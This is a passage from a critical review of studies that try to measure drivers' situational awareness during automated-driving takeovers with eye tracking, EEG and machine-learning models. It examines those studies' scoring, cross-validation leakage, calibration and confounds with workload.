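The distance and speed errors cover only paired cars, so forgetting a car lowers only the number part of the score. If a student remembers one car out of five and places it perfectly, the number part is 0.2 but the other two parts are both 1. The total score is then 0.73, slightly above average, even though the student missed four cars. Such extreme cases were probably rare, since the average number error was about one, but students could still raise their scores by leaving out any car they were unsure of.

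A rebuilt scene can also leave out things the students knew. In four clips, a car blocked the left lane and the correct response was to swerve right. Students did so 90 times and swerved left only four times. They must usually have noticed the blocking car, because when both lanes were free they swerved right 59 times and left 33 times. Yet in 31 per cent of the 90 correct responses, they left the car out of the rebuilt scene. They may have forgotten it within seconds, or found it hard to translate the driver's view into a view from above. The score therefore measures what viewers can remember and redraw, which is less than what they can act on.

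### How the model works

The eye tracker supplied 16 measures for each clip, including the number of fixations on areas such as the road and the rear-view mirror, fixation length, saccade size and pupil width. Lu and colleagues had also tried to identify which car the student was looking at, but gave up because their program could not tell apart distant cars in different lanes, even with an accurate tracker and a head support.

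Zhou and colleagues used LightGBM, a program that predicts a number by adding up the outputs of many small decision trees. One tree might lower the prediction if the viewer fixated on the mirror fewer than two times, and raise it otherwise. Each later tree is fitted to the errors that remain. A prediction takes less than a millisecond, which is fast enough for use in a car.

To see what the model relied on, the team split each prediction into a baseline and a contribution φ from each measure:

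prediction = baseline + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

The contributions are Shapley values, which come from game theory. Each is the average change in the prediction when that measure is added to the model's inputs, taken over every order in which the measures could be added. While watching one 20-second clip, a student fixated the mirror seven times and the road 26 times. The baseline prediction was 0.711. The mirror fixations raised it by about 0.04, and the road fixations lowered it by about 0.02. With the other measures included, the prediction was 0.727, and the true score was 0.747.

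The model did best with nine of the 16 measures. Its root-mean-square error was 0.121, and its predictions correlated with the true scores at 0.719. Fixations on the rear-view mirror were the most informative measure. More of them raised the predicted score, while more fixations on the road lowered it. Longer fixations were associated with higher scores. Mean pupil size ranked second but had no simple relation to the score, and it is hard to interpret because pupils also respond to light.

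Zhou and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.753 between the number of mirror fixations and their contribution φ within the model. This shows that the model treated mirror fixations consistently. It doesn't show how well mirror fixations alone predict awareness, because it isn't a correlation with the students' scores.

### Checking the error against the correlation

The error of 0.121 and the correlation of 0.719 should be consistent with each other. If a model is well calibrated, meaning that the trials it predicts at 0.8 really do average 0.8, then

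error = σ √(1 − r²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the true scores and r is the correlation. Zhou and colleagues also tested ordinary linear regression on the same eye data, and reported an error of 0.126 and a correlation of 0.361. Linear regression should be close to calibrated with this many trials, so its results reveal the spread of the scores:

σ = 0.126 / √(1 − 0.361²) ≈ 0.135

With that spread, a calibrated model with a correlation of 0.719 would have an error of

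0.135 × √(1 − 0.719²) ≈ 0.094

The published error is almost 30 per cent larger. XGBoost, a similar tree-based program, shows the same mismatch, with an error of 0.127 and a correlation of 0.691. Its error is no lower than linear regression's, although its correlation is nearly twice as high.

The tree-based models may have ranked the trials well but exaggerated the differences between them. Their predictions would then need a standard deviation of about 0.17, against 0.135 for the true scores, to produce an error of 0.121. Moving all the predictions closer to the average would easily correct this. Or the figures may come from different calculations, since the comparison involved both MATLAB and Python.

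If the correlation of 0.719 is right, the eye data account for about half of the variance in the scores. But if the error of 0.121 is right, a calibrated model would have a correlation of only about 0.44 and account for about a fifth of the variance. That error is only about a tenth lower than the 0.135 you would get by predicting the average score for everyone, without any eye data.

### The same people and clips in training and test

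The team tested the model by ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the trials into ten parts and tested the model on each part after training it on the other nine. They don't mention keeping each person's trials in the same part. If they assigned trials at random, about 30 of a student's 33 trials were in the training data when the other three were tested. The model could then learn to recognise a student with a good memory, a problem that also affects the EEG classifiers.

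The clips raise a similar problem. All the students watched the same ones, so for nearly every test trial, the training data included about 28 other people watching the same clip. If a bright clip with well-spaced cars was easy to rebuild, small pupils could be a sign of that clip and so predict a high score. This might explain why mean pupil size was so useful to the model despite having no simple relation to the score. Testing the model on new people watching new clips would settle the question.

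Eye data can also reveal how long a clip lasted. When Zhou and colleagues gave the model other information as well, clip length became the most important predictor, mainly because students did badly after one-second clips. The eye-only model did not receive clip length directly, but the fixation counts and the longest fixation largely reveal it, because a one-second clip has room for only a few fixations, none longer than a second. A car can already measure the time since the takeover request, so an eye tracker is worth adding only if it predicts better than that time alone. The team did not report a model that used only clip length.

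### Why looking at the road can lower the score

Zhou and colleagues found that more fixations on the road were associated with lower scores. In the thirty-driver simulator experiment, Liang and colleagues found that drivers who looked longer at the driving scene had better SAGAT scores. Both results can be right, because the participants had different things to look at besides the road. The students watching clips had no phone or game, so when they looked away from the road, they were often looking at a mirror. The drivers in the simulator had just been doing a non-driving task.

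Suppose each fixation on the road adds one point of awareness and each fixation on a mirror adds three, because the mirror shows cars the person hasn't seen yet. Each person makes 20 fixations.

| Person | Non-driving task | Road | Mirror | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer A, video | 0 | 16 | 4 | 28 |
| Viewer B, video | 0 | 12 | 8 | 36 |
| Driver C, simulator | 12 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Driver D, simulator | 4 | 14 | 2 | 20 |

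Of the two viewers, the one who looks at the road more knows less about the traffic, while the opposite is true of the two drivers. Yet each fixation on the road adds the same amount to what any of the four people knows.

The scoring made looking in the mirror more valuable, because a car far behind counted as much as one about to cause a crash. In the clips with five surrounding cars, one to three were not in front. Lu and colleagues found direct signs that the mirror mattered. At the end of one-second clips without a hazard, 48 per cent of students were looking in the rear-view mirror. When the car ahead was braking, only 10 per cent were, and students made larger distance errors. In longer clips, which left time to look at both the mirror and the car ahead, the hazard made no significant difference to the errors. A system trained on these scores might warn a driver for neglecting the mirror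 while they are rightly watching a stationary car they are about to hit.

Time pressure can also reverse the relationship between gaze and situation awareness. *Understanding drivers' situation awareness in highly automated driving* (2025) reports an experiment in which 39 people had three seconds, ten seconds or as long as they wanted to take in a traffic scene. With little time they looked mainly through the front window, and with more time they also looked at other areas. SAGAT scores were highest in the ten-second condition. A large share of looks at the road may therefore mean the driver has only just started to build a picture of the traffic.

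*Modeling Drivers' Situation Awareness During Takeover Using Machine Learning and Explainable AI* (2026) also has 39 participants and may use the same recordings. It identifies the total number of fixations, total dwell time and the number of switches between areas as strong predictors of awareness. All three increase when a person has longer to look. If viewing time also varied in this experiment, the model may have measured little besides that time.

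### A simulator model based on self-ratings

Avetisyan and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the video model, used a driving simulator instead. Participants played Tetris on a tablet while the car drove itself, and took over when a voice told them to. Each person made two drives of about 15 minutes. In one, the car issued a false takeover request and failed to issue a necessary one. The analysis excluded 23 of the 67 participants because physiological sensors or the simulator malfunctioned.

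The ground truth was weaker than in the video experiment because participants rated their own situational awareness, from 0 to 3, every 30 seconds. These ratings share SART's basic flaw that people don't know what they have missed. The best model used 12 of 21 measures, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.78 with the ratings and an error of 0.89.

The correlation of 0.78 and the error of 0.89 don't fit together well either. For a calibrated model, they imply that the ratings had a standard deviation of 0.89 / √(1 − 0.78²), or about 1.42. That is close to 1.5, the largest possible standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 3, which requires half of the ratings to be 0 and half to be 3. If participants had used the four ratings equally often, the standard deviation would be 1.12, and an error of 0.89 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.6.

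The two most important predictors were the participant's age and knowledge of automated vehicles. These don't change during a drive, so they can't show that a driver has just lost track of the traffic, but they can help a model learn that a particular person usually answers "3". The 44 participants gave an average of 37 ratings each. Avetisyan and colleagues, too, describe ten-fold cross-validation without mentioning a split by person.

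Fixations on the road again lowered predicted awareness, and fixations on the game raised it. Avetisyan and colleagues call this somewhat counterintuitive. They cite both Liang and colleagues and the video model for the opposite result, although road fixations also lowered predicted awareness in the video model. The explanation that worked for the videos doesn't apply here, because these drivers had a game to look at.

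Comparing the two drives gives a more intuitive result. When the automation made errors, participants looked at the road more often and at the game less often, and they rated their awareness higher. The signs of the model's coefficients may therefore reflect differences between people. If confident drivers play more and rate their awareness highly, fixations on the game will predict a high rating, even if each driver learns more about the traffic by looking at the road.

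### Gaze entropy against SAGAT

Ding and colleagues used a better ground truth and a much simpler signal. Forty-eight drivers each went through eight simulated takeovers and answered two SAGAT questions after every takeover. The team compared the scores with gaze entropy over six areas: the centre of the road, the three mirrors, the dashboard and everything else.

For the period after the driver had noticed the hazard, they report that entropy explains 94.9 per cent of the variance in SAGAT scores (p = 0.005), which remains significant after correcting for three time windows. But the regression has only three residual degrees of freedom, so it must rest on five data points, even though 48 drivers each did eight takeovers, for 384 trials in total. Two questions worth up to one point each, with half points allowed, give five possible scores from 0 to 2. The five data points are presumably the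 average entropy at each score.

Averaging removes most of the variation between individual drivers. Entropy could vary widely from trial to trial and be only very slightly higher on average for drivers with higher scores. The five averages could then lie almost on a straight line even though a single driver's entropy would barely predict that driver's score. An analysis of all 384 trials would show how well entropy predicts individual scores.

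The regression line itself suggests that the differences are tiny:

SAGAT score = −19.66 + 20.23 H

The whole range of scores, from 0 to 2, corresponds to a change in entropy of just 0.1, from about 0.97 to 1.07. Take a driver who spends 78 per cent of the time on the road, 14 per cent on the left mirror and 8 per cent on the dashboard:

H = −(0.78 log₂ 0.78 + 0.14 log₂ 0.14 + 0.08 log₂ 0.08) ≈ 0.97

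The line predicts a score of about 0. If the shares are 74, 17 and 9 per cent instead, the entropy is 1.07 and the predicted score is about 2. Over ten seconds, these drivers differ by 0.4 seconds of looking away from the road, roughly one glance. That is too small a difference for a car to classify one driver as fully aware and the other as completely unaware. A small calibration error that moved a few fixations from the mirror to the road would reverse the classification.

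Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Driver's Situation Awareness in Virtual Driving*, found no significant correlation between gaze entropy and driving performance (about 0.1 across 56 drives by 14 people). This is only weak evidence against entropy as a measure of awareness, because participants drove by hand on roads without pedestrians or traffic lights, and performance meant holding a steady speed, which requires little understanding of traffic. Each person drove the same route four times at one-week intervals, and other researchers could use this design to test whether gaze measures are repeatable.

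### Predicting reaction time without a test of awareness

*Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, published in August 2026, uses no ground truth for awareness. Drivers in a simulator watched videos or read news and sent messages until a takeover request came. The researchers combined pupil area, saccade duration and fixation duration from the five seconds before the request into what they call an SA-related score.

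They used a formula called CRITIC to weight the measures at 36, 33 and 31 per cent. It gives more weight to a measure that varies a lot and correlates weakly with the others, but neither property shows that the measure reflects awareness. A broken sensor that produced random numbers could get a large weight, because its output would have both properties.

The researchers also decided in advance whether a higher value on each measure would raise or lower the awareness estimate. They treated long fixations as a sign of low awareness, reasoning that the driver is struggling to process information. In the video experiment, however, longer fixations went with higher scores, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to viewers holding more cars in memory. The same eye movements would therefore change the two systems' estimates in opposite directions. The non-driving task also significantly affected all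 three measures, so a long fixation before the request may only mean that the driver was watching a film instead of reading.

Their best model classified reaction times with 81.8 per cent accuracy, and the SA-related score contributed more to it than age, driving experience or the type of task. But the researchers tested it on only about 22 trials, a random fifth of the 108. It classified 18 correctly, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for its accuracy runs from roughly 61 to 93 per cent. The next-best model classified 16 correctly. Because the split was random, trials from the same driver could also appear in both the training and test data.

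The 108 trials came from 27 of the 42 participants. The researchers excluded the other 15 because of incomplete eye recordings, lost signals or abnormal responses. The drivers wore eye-tracking glasses in a simulator, where recording eye movements is much easier than with a dashboard camera on a motorway.

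## Looking and noticing: a recognition test at left turns

Gaze entropy and fixation counts describe how a person looks at a whole scene. To warn a driver about the fast car in the left lane, a system would need to determine whether the driver has noticed that particular car. If it uses the simplest rule, which treats the road users a driver has looked at as noticed and all others as missed, it may give a needless warning about a cyclist the driver noticed out of the corner of the eye, or fail to warn about a motorcycle the driver looked straight at without registering.

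Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2021) report in *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* that developers often evaluate such systems only qualitatively, on a few illustrative scenes. Stapel and colleagues at Delft University of Technology went further by testing which road users drivers recognised after driving past them on real roads.

### Ninety-one left turns in Delft

Thirteen men, all staff or students in the researchers' department, manually drove a Toyota Prius along a street in Delft. Each made seven left turns, at three T-junctions and two crossroads, where they had to give way to oncoming cars, cyclists and pedestrians.

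Four cameras inside the car recorded the driver's gaze, typically to within 1.2 degrees. Two more cameras near the top of the windscreen filmed the road. Software detected the road users in these images, estimated their distance and tracked their movement. The researchers calculated the horizontal angle between the driver's gaze and the centre of each road user. They left out the vertical angle because the car's pitching disturbed it. The smallest horizontal angle reached while the software was tracking a road user shows how directly the driver looked at it. For scale, a thumb at arm's length is about two degrees wide and a fist about ten.

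After each turn, the driver parked, looked at pictures on the car's central display and picked out the ones they recognised. On average, eight showed road users from the turn just made, and twelve were dummy pictures from an earlier session at the same junction. About a minute passed between the turn and the test, half spent parking and half preparing the pictures. One researcher also judged which road users had been relevant to the turn, for instance because the driver had to give way to them.

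### What gaze predicted

Drivers looked within two degrees of 73 per cent of the relevant road users and 28 per cent of the irrelevant ones. A statistical model based on gaze classified the two groups with 73 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The same gaze measures hardly predicted which road users the driver would recognise. Drivers recognised so few that always predicting "not recognised" would be correct 70.7 per cent of the time. The gaze model was correct 72.8 per cent of the time, or 15 more correct predictions out of 706.

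Accuracy is a blunt measure here, however. A model gains accuracy only if it can find a group of road users that drivers recognised more than half of the time, and looking directly at a road user didn't raise recognition that far. The published counts show this when split by relevance:

| Closest the gaze came | Relevant road users recognised | Irrelevant road users recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2° | 103 of 257 (40%) | 21 of 98 (21%) |
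| 2–5° | 16 of 37 (43%) | 16 of 66 (24%) |
| 5–10° | 11 of 27 (41%) | 10 of 56 (18%) |
| Over 10° | 6 of 32 (19%) | 24 of 133 (18%) |

Across all road users, recognition falls steadily as the angle between the driver's gaze and the road user grows, from 35 per cent under two degrees to 18 per cent over ten. Much of that decline arises because drivers look more directly at relevant road users and also remember them better. Among relevant road users, recognition stays at about 40 per cent out to ten degrees and then halves, although this drop is based on only 32 road users. Among irrelevant ones, the angle makes little difference. Whether the driver's gaze came within ten degrees of a relevant road user may therefore help indicate awareness, but whether it landed exactly on the road user seems to add very little.

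### Recognised without a direct look

Most surprisingly, drivers recognised 18 per cent (30 of 165) of the road users that never came within ten degrees of their gaze, as the bottom row of the table shows. Stapel and colleagues conclude that fixation locations are not enough to monitor awareness.

Some of those 30 choices must be mistakes. Drivers also picked 6.7 per cent of the dummies, and at that rate they would have picked about 11 of the 165 road users without having noticed any of them. They picked about 19 more than chance would explain.

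Measuring the angle to a road user's centre can also make it appear that a driver never looked at a car when they looked straight at its front. If a 4.5-metre car crosses ten metres ahead, its front is almost 13 degrees from its centre. But this can't explain the result, because pedestrians and bicycles are much shorter than cars and drivers recognised 20 of 104 of them (19 per cent).

A harder objection is that the cameras filming the road covered only 62 degrees, 31 to each side, and a driver turning left often looks further round than that. If the driver looked at a cyclist before the cyclist came into the cameras' view, the researchers could not record it. Drivers may therefore have looked directly at an unknown number of the 30 after all.

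Other evidence makes peripheral noticing plausible. Biswas and Admoni (2023), in *Characterizing Drivers' Peripheral Vision via the Functional Field of View*, had ten people drive in virtual reality and press a paddle whenever a red ball appeared in view for a quarter of a second. Drivers were worse at detecting the ball just after a saccade and improved as the eye stayed still. They were also worse when the ball appeared above the point they were looking at, but not in a similar test without driving. A fixed limit of ten degrees would therefore be too simple, because how far a driver can notice things depends on the direction and on how long the eye has rested. Detecting a red ball is also easier than identifying a cyclist. *Peripheral vision in real-world tasks* (2022), a systematic review, recommends comparing performance when people may look at a certain place with performance when they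 may not. That would test peripheral noticing more directly than the left turns did.

### What a low recognition rate means

Stapel and colleagues warn that their test had "suboptimal psychometric properties", meaning that it did not measure awareness accurately enough. Drivers recognised only 29 per cent of the real road users, yet the researchers saw no unsafe driving. If the drivers had really overlooked the other 71 per cent, including most of the people and vehicles they had to give way to, some of the turns should have been unsafe. The drivers rated the test's difficulty at 8.6 out of 10.

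Forgetting is one likely reason. Another is that the pictures may not have matched what drivers remember. A driver waiting to turn needs to know that a car is coming and how fast, but not whether it is a silver Volkswagen or a silver Toyota. The pictures were cropped closely and showed little of the surrounding road. A map next to each picture showed the road user's path, but the drivers said they relied mainly on the pictures.

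Forgetting limits the study's two main conclusions to different degrees. A driver who picks out a real road user has probably noticed it, so the test can show that peripheral noticing happens. Because drivers forget, it probably happens more often than the test detects. But a driver who doesn't pick out a road user may have noticed it and forgotten it a minute later, so the failure to predict recognition from gaze is weak evidence that gaze can't predict awareness.

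*On-road Assessment of Driver Workload and Awareness in Automated Vehicles* (Stapel, 2021), a dissertation, recommends further work on the test to reduce forgetting, followed by a comparison with established measures of situational awareness. The original paper suggests showing more of the surroundings and choosing the pictures automatically, which could bring the delay below 30 seconds.

Stapel and colleagues also used their data to estimate how often a gaze-based system would warn drivers. Warning about every road user that stayed more than ten degrees from the driver's gaze would produce 1.8 warnings per junction. Limiting the warnings to relevant road users would cut this to 0.35, or about one every three junctions. However, the system would have to judge relevance from the traffic, not from the driver's gaze. A model that infers relevance from gaze would class a relevant cyclist as irrelevant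 if the driver never looked at them.

### Looking at a motorcycle and failing to report it

Crash investigators have long known of drivers who pull out in front of a motorcycle after apparently looking in its direction. Robbins, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *The 'Saw but Forgot' error*, reproduced the problem in a simulator. In the last of their three experiments, 45 people wearing eye-tracking glasses drove up to a crossroads with one vehicle approaching from each side. The team first measured the distance at which each driver pulled out half of the time, then placed the vehicles at that distance. As soon as the driver began to pull out, the simulation stopped and the driver had to say which vehicles were coming.

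Sixteen drivers failed to report a motorcycle, but only three failed to report a car. Eleven of the 16 had looked directly at the motorcycle. They had looked at it for about as long as they looked at a motorcycle they did report, although with so few cases only a large difference would have been detectable.

The clearest differences were in what drivers did after their last look at the motorcycle. Drivers who failed to report it pulled out an average of 2.2 seconds after that look, compared with 1.0 second for those who reported it. They also turned their heads more often in between. Robbins and colleagues suggest that these drivers saw the motorcycle, but that looking at the other side of the junction displaced it from memory. The experiment can't rule out that they never registered it and kept searching for a second vehicle they expected to be there.

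Whether the driver failed to register the motorcycle or saw it and forgot it matters a great deal for measurement, even though the driver pulls out unaware in both cases. Fixation-related band power might in principle show whether a look registered, but it could not show that the driver would forget the motorcycle two seconds later. If drivers can forget a vehicle that quickly when it is about to hit them, a delay of one minute could easily account for many of the unrecognised road users in Delft.

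### Adding peripheral vision and memory

Researchers who want to keep using gaze have built models that account for peripheral vision and forgetting. *Improving Driver Situation Awareness Prediction using Human Visual Sensory and Memory Mechanism* (Zhu, Misu and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known one, from the carmaker Honda. The study used recordings from 44 people who moved a steering wheel and pedals along with a video of a drive. The video paused eight times, and the pedestrians and vehicles vanished. As in SAGAT, participants then had to say where each had been. This gave 1,232 answers about 28 road users.

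To represent peripheral vision, the team drew four circles around the gaze point, with radii from 2.5 to 15 degrees. For each circle, the model received the total time a road user had spent inside the circle, the time since the road user was last inside, and the road user's average distance from the gaze point.

The memory part builds on an old finding in psychology that people can hold about seven items in mind. A first model estimates how likely the driver is to be aware of each road user and ranks them. A second model then receives a memory score for each one:

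M = tanh(R − 7)

where R is the rank. The score is close to −1 for the top five and close to +1 from ninth place down, so the second model can lower its estimate for road users that probably no longer fit in memory.

| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always answer "not aware") | 55.8% |
| Looked within 2.5° for at least 0.12 seconds | 54.9% |
| Gaze distance and position of the road user | 62.0% |
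| The same, plus peripheral vision | 62.3% |
| Gaze distance, position and properties of the road user | 69.9% |
| The same, plus peripheral vision | 71.5% |
| The same, plus peripheral vision and memory | 72.4% |

Peripheral vision and memory contribute little. Memory adds 0.9 percentage points, or about 11 of the 1,232 answers, and the team set the memory limit at seven items because that number worked best. The scenes contained 7.5 road users on average, so in many of them the limit could exclude few road users, if any.

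The largest gain, of almost eight points, comes from properties of the road users, such as how much they stand out from the background and whether their path crosses the car's. People labelled several of these by hand. One property marks road users that had just crossed the border of an answer area when the video paused. Participants might place these wrongly even if they were aware of them, so this property helps to predict mistakes in the test rather than awareness. Zhu and colleagues report no model that uses these properties without gaze. Such a model could identify pedestrians whom people often miss, but it couldn't be used to detect whether a particular driver had missed one, because its output would be the same for every driver.

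The table also understates how well the simple looking rule works, since 54.9 per cent applies to only one choice of angle and duration. Zhu and colleagues calculated the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen noticed road user above a randomly chosen missed one. By varying the angle, they got 0.713 for the looking rule. That is better than the 0.681 for the model with gaze distance and position, and not far below the 0.762 for the full model. Adding memory slightly lowered the area, from 0.768 to 0.762.

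Participants in the Delft and Honda experiments had to remember what they had noticed. In *Modeling Drivers' Situational Awareness from Eye Gaze for Driving Assistance*, Biswas, Gupta and colleagues (2024) avoided this by having 20 people drive in virtual reality and press a button as soon as they noticed each road user. A rule that counted road users as noticed if the driver had looked at them in the past ten seconds was correct 46.9 per cent of the time, whereas always answering "unaware" was correct 53 per cent of the time. Forgetting before a test therefore does not fully explain the rule's failure, although some of its errors may involve road users that drivers had looked at more than ten seconds earlier.

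Biswas and colleagues partly rebuilt the Honda model, which reached 65.5 per cent on their data, while their own neural network reached 72.3 per cent. Their network uses a map of where the road users are and where the driver has recently looked. The team tested it on drivers who were not in the training data. But the road users that drivers missed were usually further away and looked smaller, so the network could have learned much of its skill from size alone. The team did not report a version without gaze for comparison. Drivers also had to press a button for everything they noticed, which may have made them search the scene more thoroughly than usual.

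### Whether the look came when it was needed

In *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment*, De Winter, Eisma and colleagues (2018) defend gaze measures by questioning the use of SAGAT as the ground truth. They argue that SAGAT tests what people can remember and put into words, and that drivers act on much that they can neither remember nor describe. They had 86 people watch six dials for about ten minutes and press the space bar whenever a needle crossed a limit. Each person's gaze score was the percentage of crossings during which they glanced at the right dial. People with higher scores detected more crossings, with a correlation of 0.78. Their answers to SAGAT questions, given when the screen went blank, were only weakly related to performance.

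Part of that 0.78 correlation is built into the task, because it is hard to see a needle cross a line without looking at the dial. The figure also describes differences between people over ten minutes. For single crossings the correlation was 0.31, so a glance accounted for about a tenth of the variation in whether the person responded. The lower figure is more relevant to takeovers, because a takeover is a single event.

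Scoring looks by their timing is still useful, but on the road someone has to define what the driver needs to look at and when. *Eye Tracking in Driver Attention Research* (Ahlström, Kircher and colleagues, 2021) proposes doing this with a theory called Minimum Required Attention. For each manoeuvre, the analyst lists the areas the driver has to check and the stretch of road on which each check has to happen. Suppose a driver who plans to go straight on at a junction glances right and happens to look at a cyclist riding away. Most eye-tracking analyses would record a look at a cyclist. Under Minimum Required Attention, the glance counts as a check for traffic from the right, and the driver still has to check left. A look at an empty road counts too, because the driver needs to know that nothing is coming.

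At the roadworks, this approach would require the driver to look in the left mirror before changing lanes, recently enough for the fast car to have been visible. Many mirror fixations would not be enough on their own. *Towards a Context-Dependent Multi-Buffer Driver Distraction Detection Algorithm* (Ahlström, Georgoulas and Kircher, 2021) describes initial work on automating such checks. An earlier version of the program had a single time buffer that drained while the driver looked away from the road ahead and refilled when they looked back. The new version has several buffers, so it can account for what the situation requires.

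Ahlström and colleagues acknowledge that they have no straightforward way to determine how much looking is enough, or whether peripheral vision would have been enough. A driver who checks over the shoulder may see an overtaking car in peripheral vision while the eye tracker records a look at the guardrail. The 11 drivers who looked at the motorcycle and then pulled out in front of it could have passed a check of whether they had looked enough, unless the check also required the look to be recent.

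## Task load: is the signal awareness or effort?

Drivers can look straight at a motorcycle and fail to notice it because their minds are busy with something else. Task load can therefore lower situational awareness, but it can also change theta power, alpha power and eye movements while awareness stays the same. A signal may correlate with SAGAT scores, and so appear to measure awareness, only because harder tasks both increase effort and reduce awareness.

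As a task becomes harder, theta power usually rises over the front of the head and alpha power falls toward the back. But the pattern varies with the task. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* (2026) describes earlier work in which high load changed only alpha power while people memorised material, and only theta power while they tried to recognise it. An analyst subtracting the effect of load from an EEG signal therefore can't use the same correction for every non-driving task.

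### Six invented drivers

Suppose three drivers do an easy non-driving task before a takeover request and three other drivers do a hard one. An experimenter records their theta power and then asks them ten SAGAT questions.

| Driver | Non-driving task | Theta power (µV²) | SAGAT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Easy | 4 | 8 |
| B | Easy | 5 | 9 |
| C | Easy | 6 | 8 |
| D | Hard | 8 | 4 |
| E | Hard | 9 | 5 |
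| F | Hard | 10 | 4 |

Across all six drivers, theta power and SAGAT scores have a correlation of −0.90, but the correlation is exactly zero among the three who did the easy task and among the three who did the hard task. Theta power indicates which task a driver was doing, and the car may already have that information if the task ran on its own screen. A specific signal of awareness would also show that drivers B and E knew more than the others who did the same task, which theta power can't do.

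Comparing drivers within each task, or adding task difficulty to the statistical model, can reveal when a signal reflects effort rather than awareness. But a hard task can also lower awareness, for example by keeping a driver from noticing a lorry. Removing all the variation associated with load therefore removes some real differences in awareness too.

A car maker can't rely on a signal of effort to detect low awareness, because high effort doesn't always mean low awareness. A driver working out how to merge at roadworks makes a great effort and may understand the traffic very well. After half an hour of gazing at an empty motorway, a driver may miss the cones while making hardly any effort.

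### Predicting the next hazard

Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, tried to show that an EEG signal can measure awareness separately from workload. Most of the team, including Mica Endsley, had already worked on a driving experiment, published in 2024, on projection, the third level of situational awareness. The researchers recorded EEG and functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which shines light through the scalp to measure oxygen in the blood. A busy area of the brain receives more oxygenated blood, but the change takes several seconds, so fNIRS is much slower than EEG.

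*Assessing Situation Awareness (SA) Using Single- or Dual-Location functional Near Infrared Spectroscopy* (2023) describes the task in an earlier stage of the work, with 22 students and 22 Army personnel. They watched a clip filmed from the driver's seat and then had to say which hazard was about to occur. In the 2024 experiment, theta and beta power were the EEG measures most sensitive to how quickly people answered. Oxygenated blood was the fNIRS measure most sensitive to whether they were right. (The paper's summary for practitioners instead links all three measures to accuracy.)

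Accuracy is a better ground truth than response time. Two people may both foresee that a pedestrian will step out from behind a bus, yet one answers in two seconds and the other, who is tired or cautious, takes four. A measure that separates them reflects something other than what they know. The clips could also cause the same problem as the tasks in the invented example. If some hazards are harder to foresee, people will need more effort and time to answer, so theta power could correlate with response time across clips without being related to any individual's awareness.

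### The engagement index

In 2025 Festa and colleagues used a measure that combines all three EEG bands, the engagement index:

E = β / (α + θ)

where β, α and θ are the power in the beta, alpha and theta bands. The reasoning, as *AttentivU*, a paper on monitoring learners' engagement, explains it, is that beta power rises with active mental work, while alpha and theta power rise as alertness drops. This fits awkwardly with the finding that theta power over the front of the head rises with effort, so it matters where the electrodes are. The limits of the bands matter too. *AttentivU* sets beta at 11 to 20 hertz, which includes some of what others count as alpha and leaves out more than half of the usual beta range.

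A ratio can change for several reasons. Suppose a driver has a beta power of 6, an alpha power of 8 and a theta power of 4, so E is 6/12, or 0.5. If the driver looks up at a busy scene and alpha power halves, E rises to 6/8, or 0.75. If the driver instead clenches the jaw and muscle activity adds 3 to the beta power, E also rises to 0.75, this time from 9/12.

Other researchers have long used this index to measure workload. *Applications of EEG indices for the quantification of human cognitive performance* (2020), a systematic review, reports that the index correlates directly with task load and calls it very effective for quantifying workload. Festa and colleagues therefore needed strong evidence that it could measure awareness independently of workload.

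Their participants worked at three levels of difficulty on the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, the set of pilot-like computer tasks that Shen and colleagues also used. In a fourth condition, they only monitored the automation. The team recorded EEG from 29 people and fNIRS from 24; 18 people provided both. Participants answered SAGAT questions and rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on factors such as mental demand, effort and frustration.

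In outline, the statistical model was

SAGAT = b₀ + b₁E + b₂ × rated workload + b₃ × difficulty + b₄ × performance + u + e

where u again allows for each person's usual level and e is what remains. The index, measured over the back of the head, still predicted SAGAT scores after the model had accounted for everything else (b₁ differed significantly from zero). Festa and colleagues conclude that it can measure awareness directly. The fNIRS signals did not correlate with SAGAT scores, although the variability of oxygenated blood predicted how well people performed the task. The link between oxygenated blood and accuracy in the driving experiment therefore did not carry over.

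### Is the index independent of workload?

Adjusting for difficulty handles the simplest form of the problem, because the researchers set the difficulty and knew it exactly. But load also varies between people doing the same task, and from one moment to the next. The model depends on participants' ratings to account for that variation, and those ratings are imprecise.

Suppose load correlates with the index at a and with awareness at b, and the index has no other connection to awareness. The index and awareness will then have a correlation of ab. If the ratings of load have a reliability of ρ, adjusting for them leaves a correlation of

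r = ab(1 − ρ) / √[(1 − a²ρ)(1 − b²ρ)]

Perfect ratings (ρ = 1) would bring the correlation to zero. With a = 0.7, b = −0.7 and ρ = 0.5, it only shrinks from −0.49 to −0.32. A correlation of that size could easily be statistically significant with 116 combinations of person and condition (29 people in four conditions).

Adjusting for performance means comparing people who performed equally well, which can make effort and awareness negatively correlated even if they are unrelated overall. Suppose performance is simply awareness plus effort. If two people both score 10, the one who put in 6 points of effort must have had 4 of awareness, and the one who put in 4 must have had 6.

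In both of these examples, the index would rise as awareness falls, so neither could explain a result in which higher engagement goes with higher awareness. Such a result would probably occur because people who engage more with a task learn more about it. The index would then measure a cause of awareness, which could be useful, but only if the person is engaged with what they need to know about.

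This is why it matters that the task was not driving. The SAGAT questions were about the same task that participants were working on or monitoring, so engagement could only help. In a car with conditional automation, a driver fully engaged in a game of Tetris might have as high an engagement index as one studying the traffic, while being almost unaware of the traffic. Festa and colleagues did not test this case, which is the one a car maker most needs to detect.

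Participants' situational awareness scores (SAGAT) were about half as high when they were monitoring as when they were actively working, even though monitoring gave them less to do. A system that warned drivers only when their effort was high would therefore miss those who had lost track of events because they had too little to do.

EEG measures distinguished monitoring from active work with 76 per cent accuracy. Three of the four conditions involved active work, so if each supplied the same amount of data, always answering "active" would be correct 75 per cent of the time. If the team balanced the two classes, guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time, and 76 per cent would be clearly better than chance. Active work also involves more hand movements than monitoring, so a classifier could use signals from muscles or movement planning. A car doesn't need EEG to detect this difference,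 because its software already tracks whether the automation is on.

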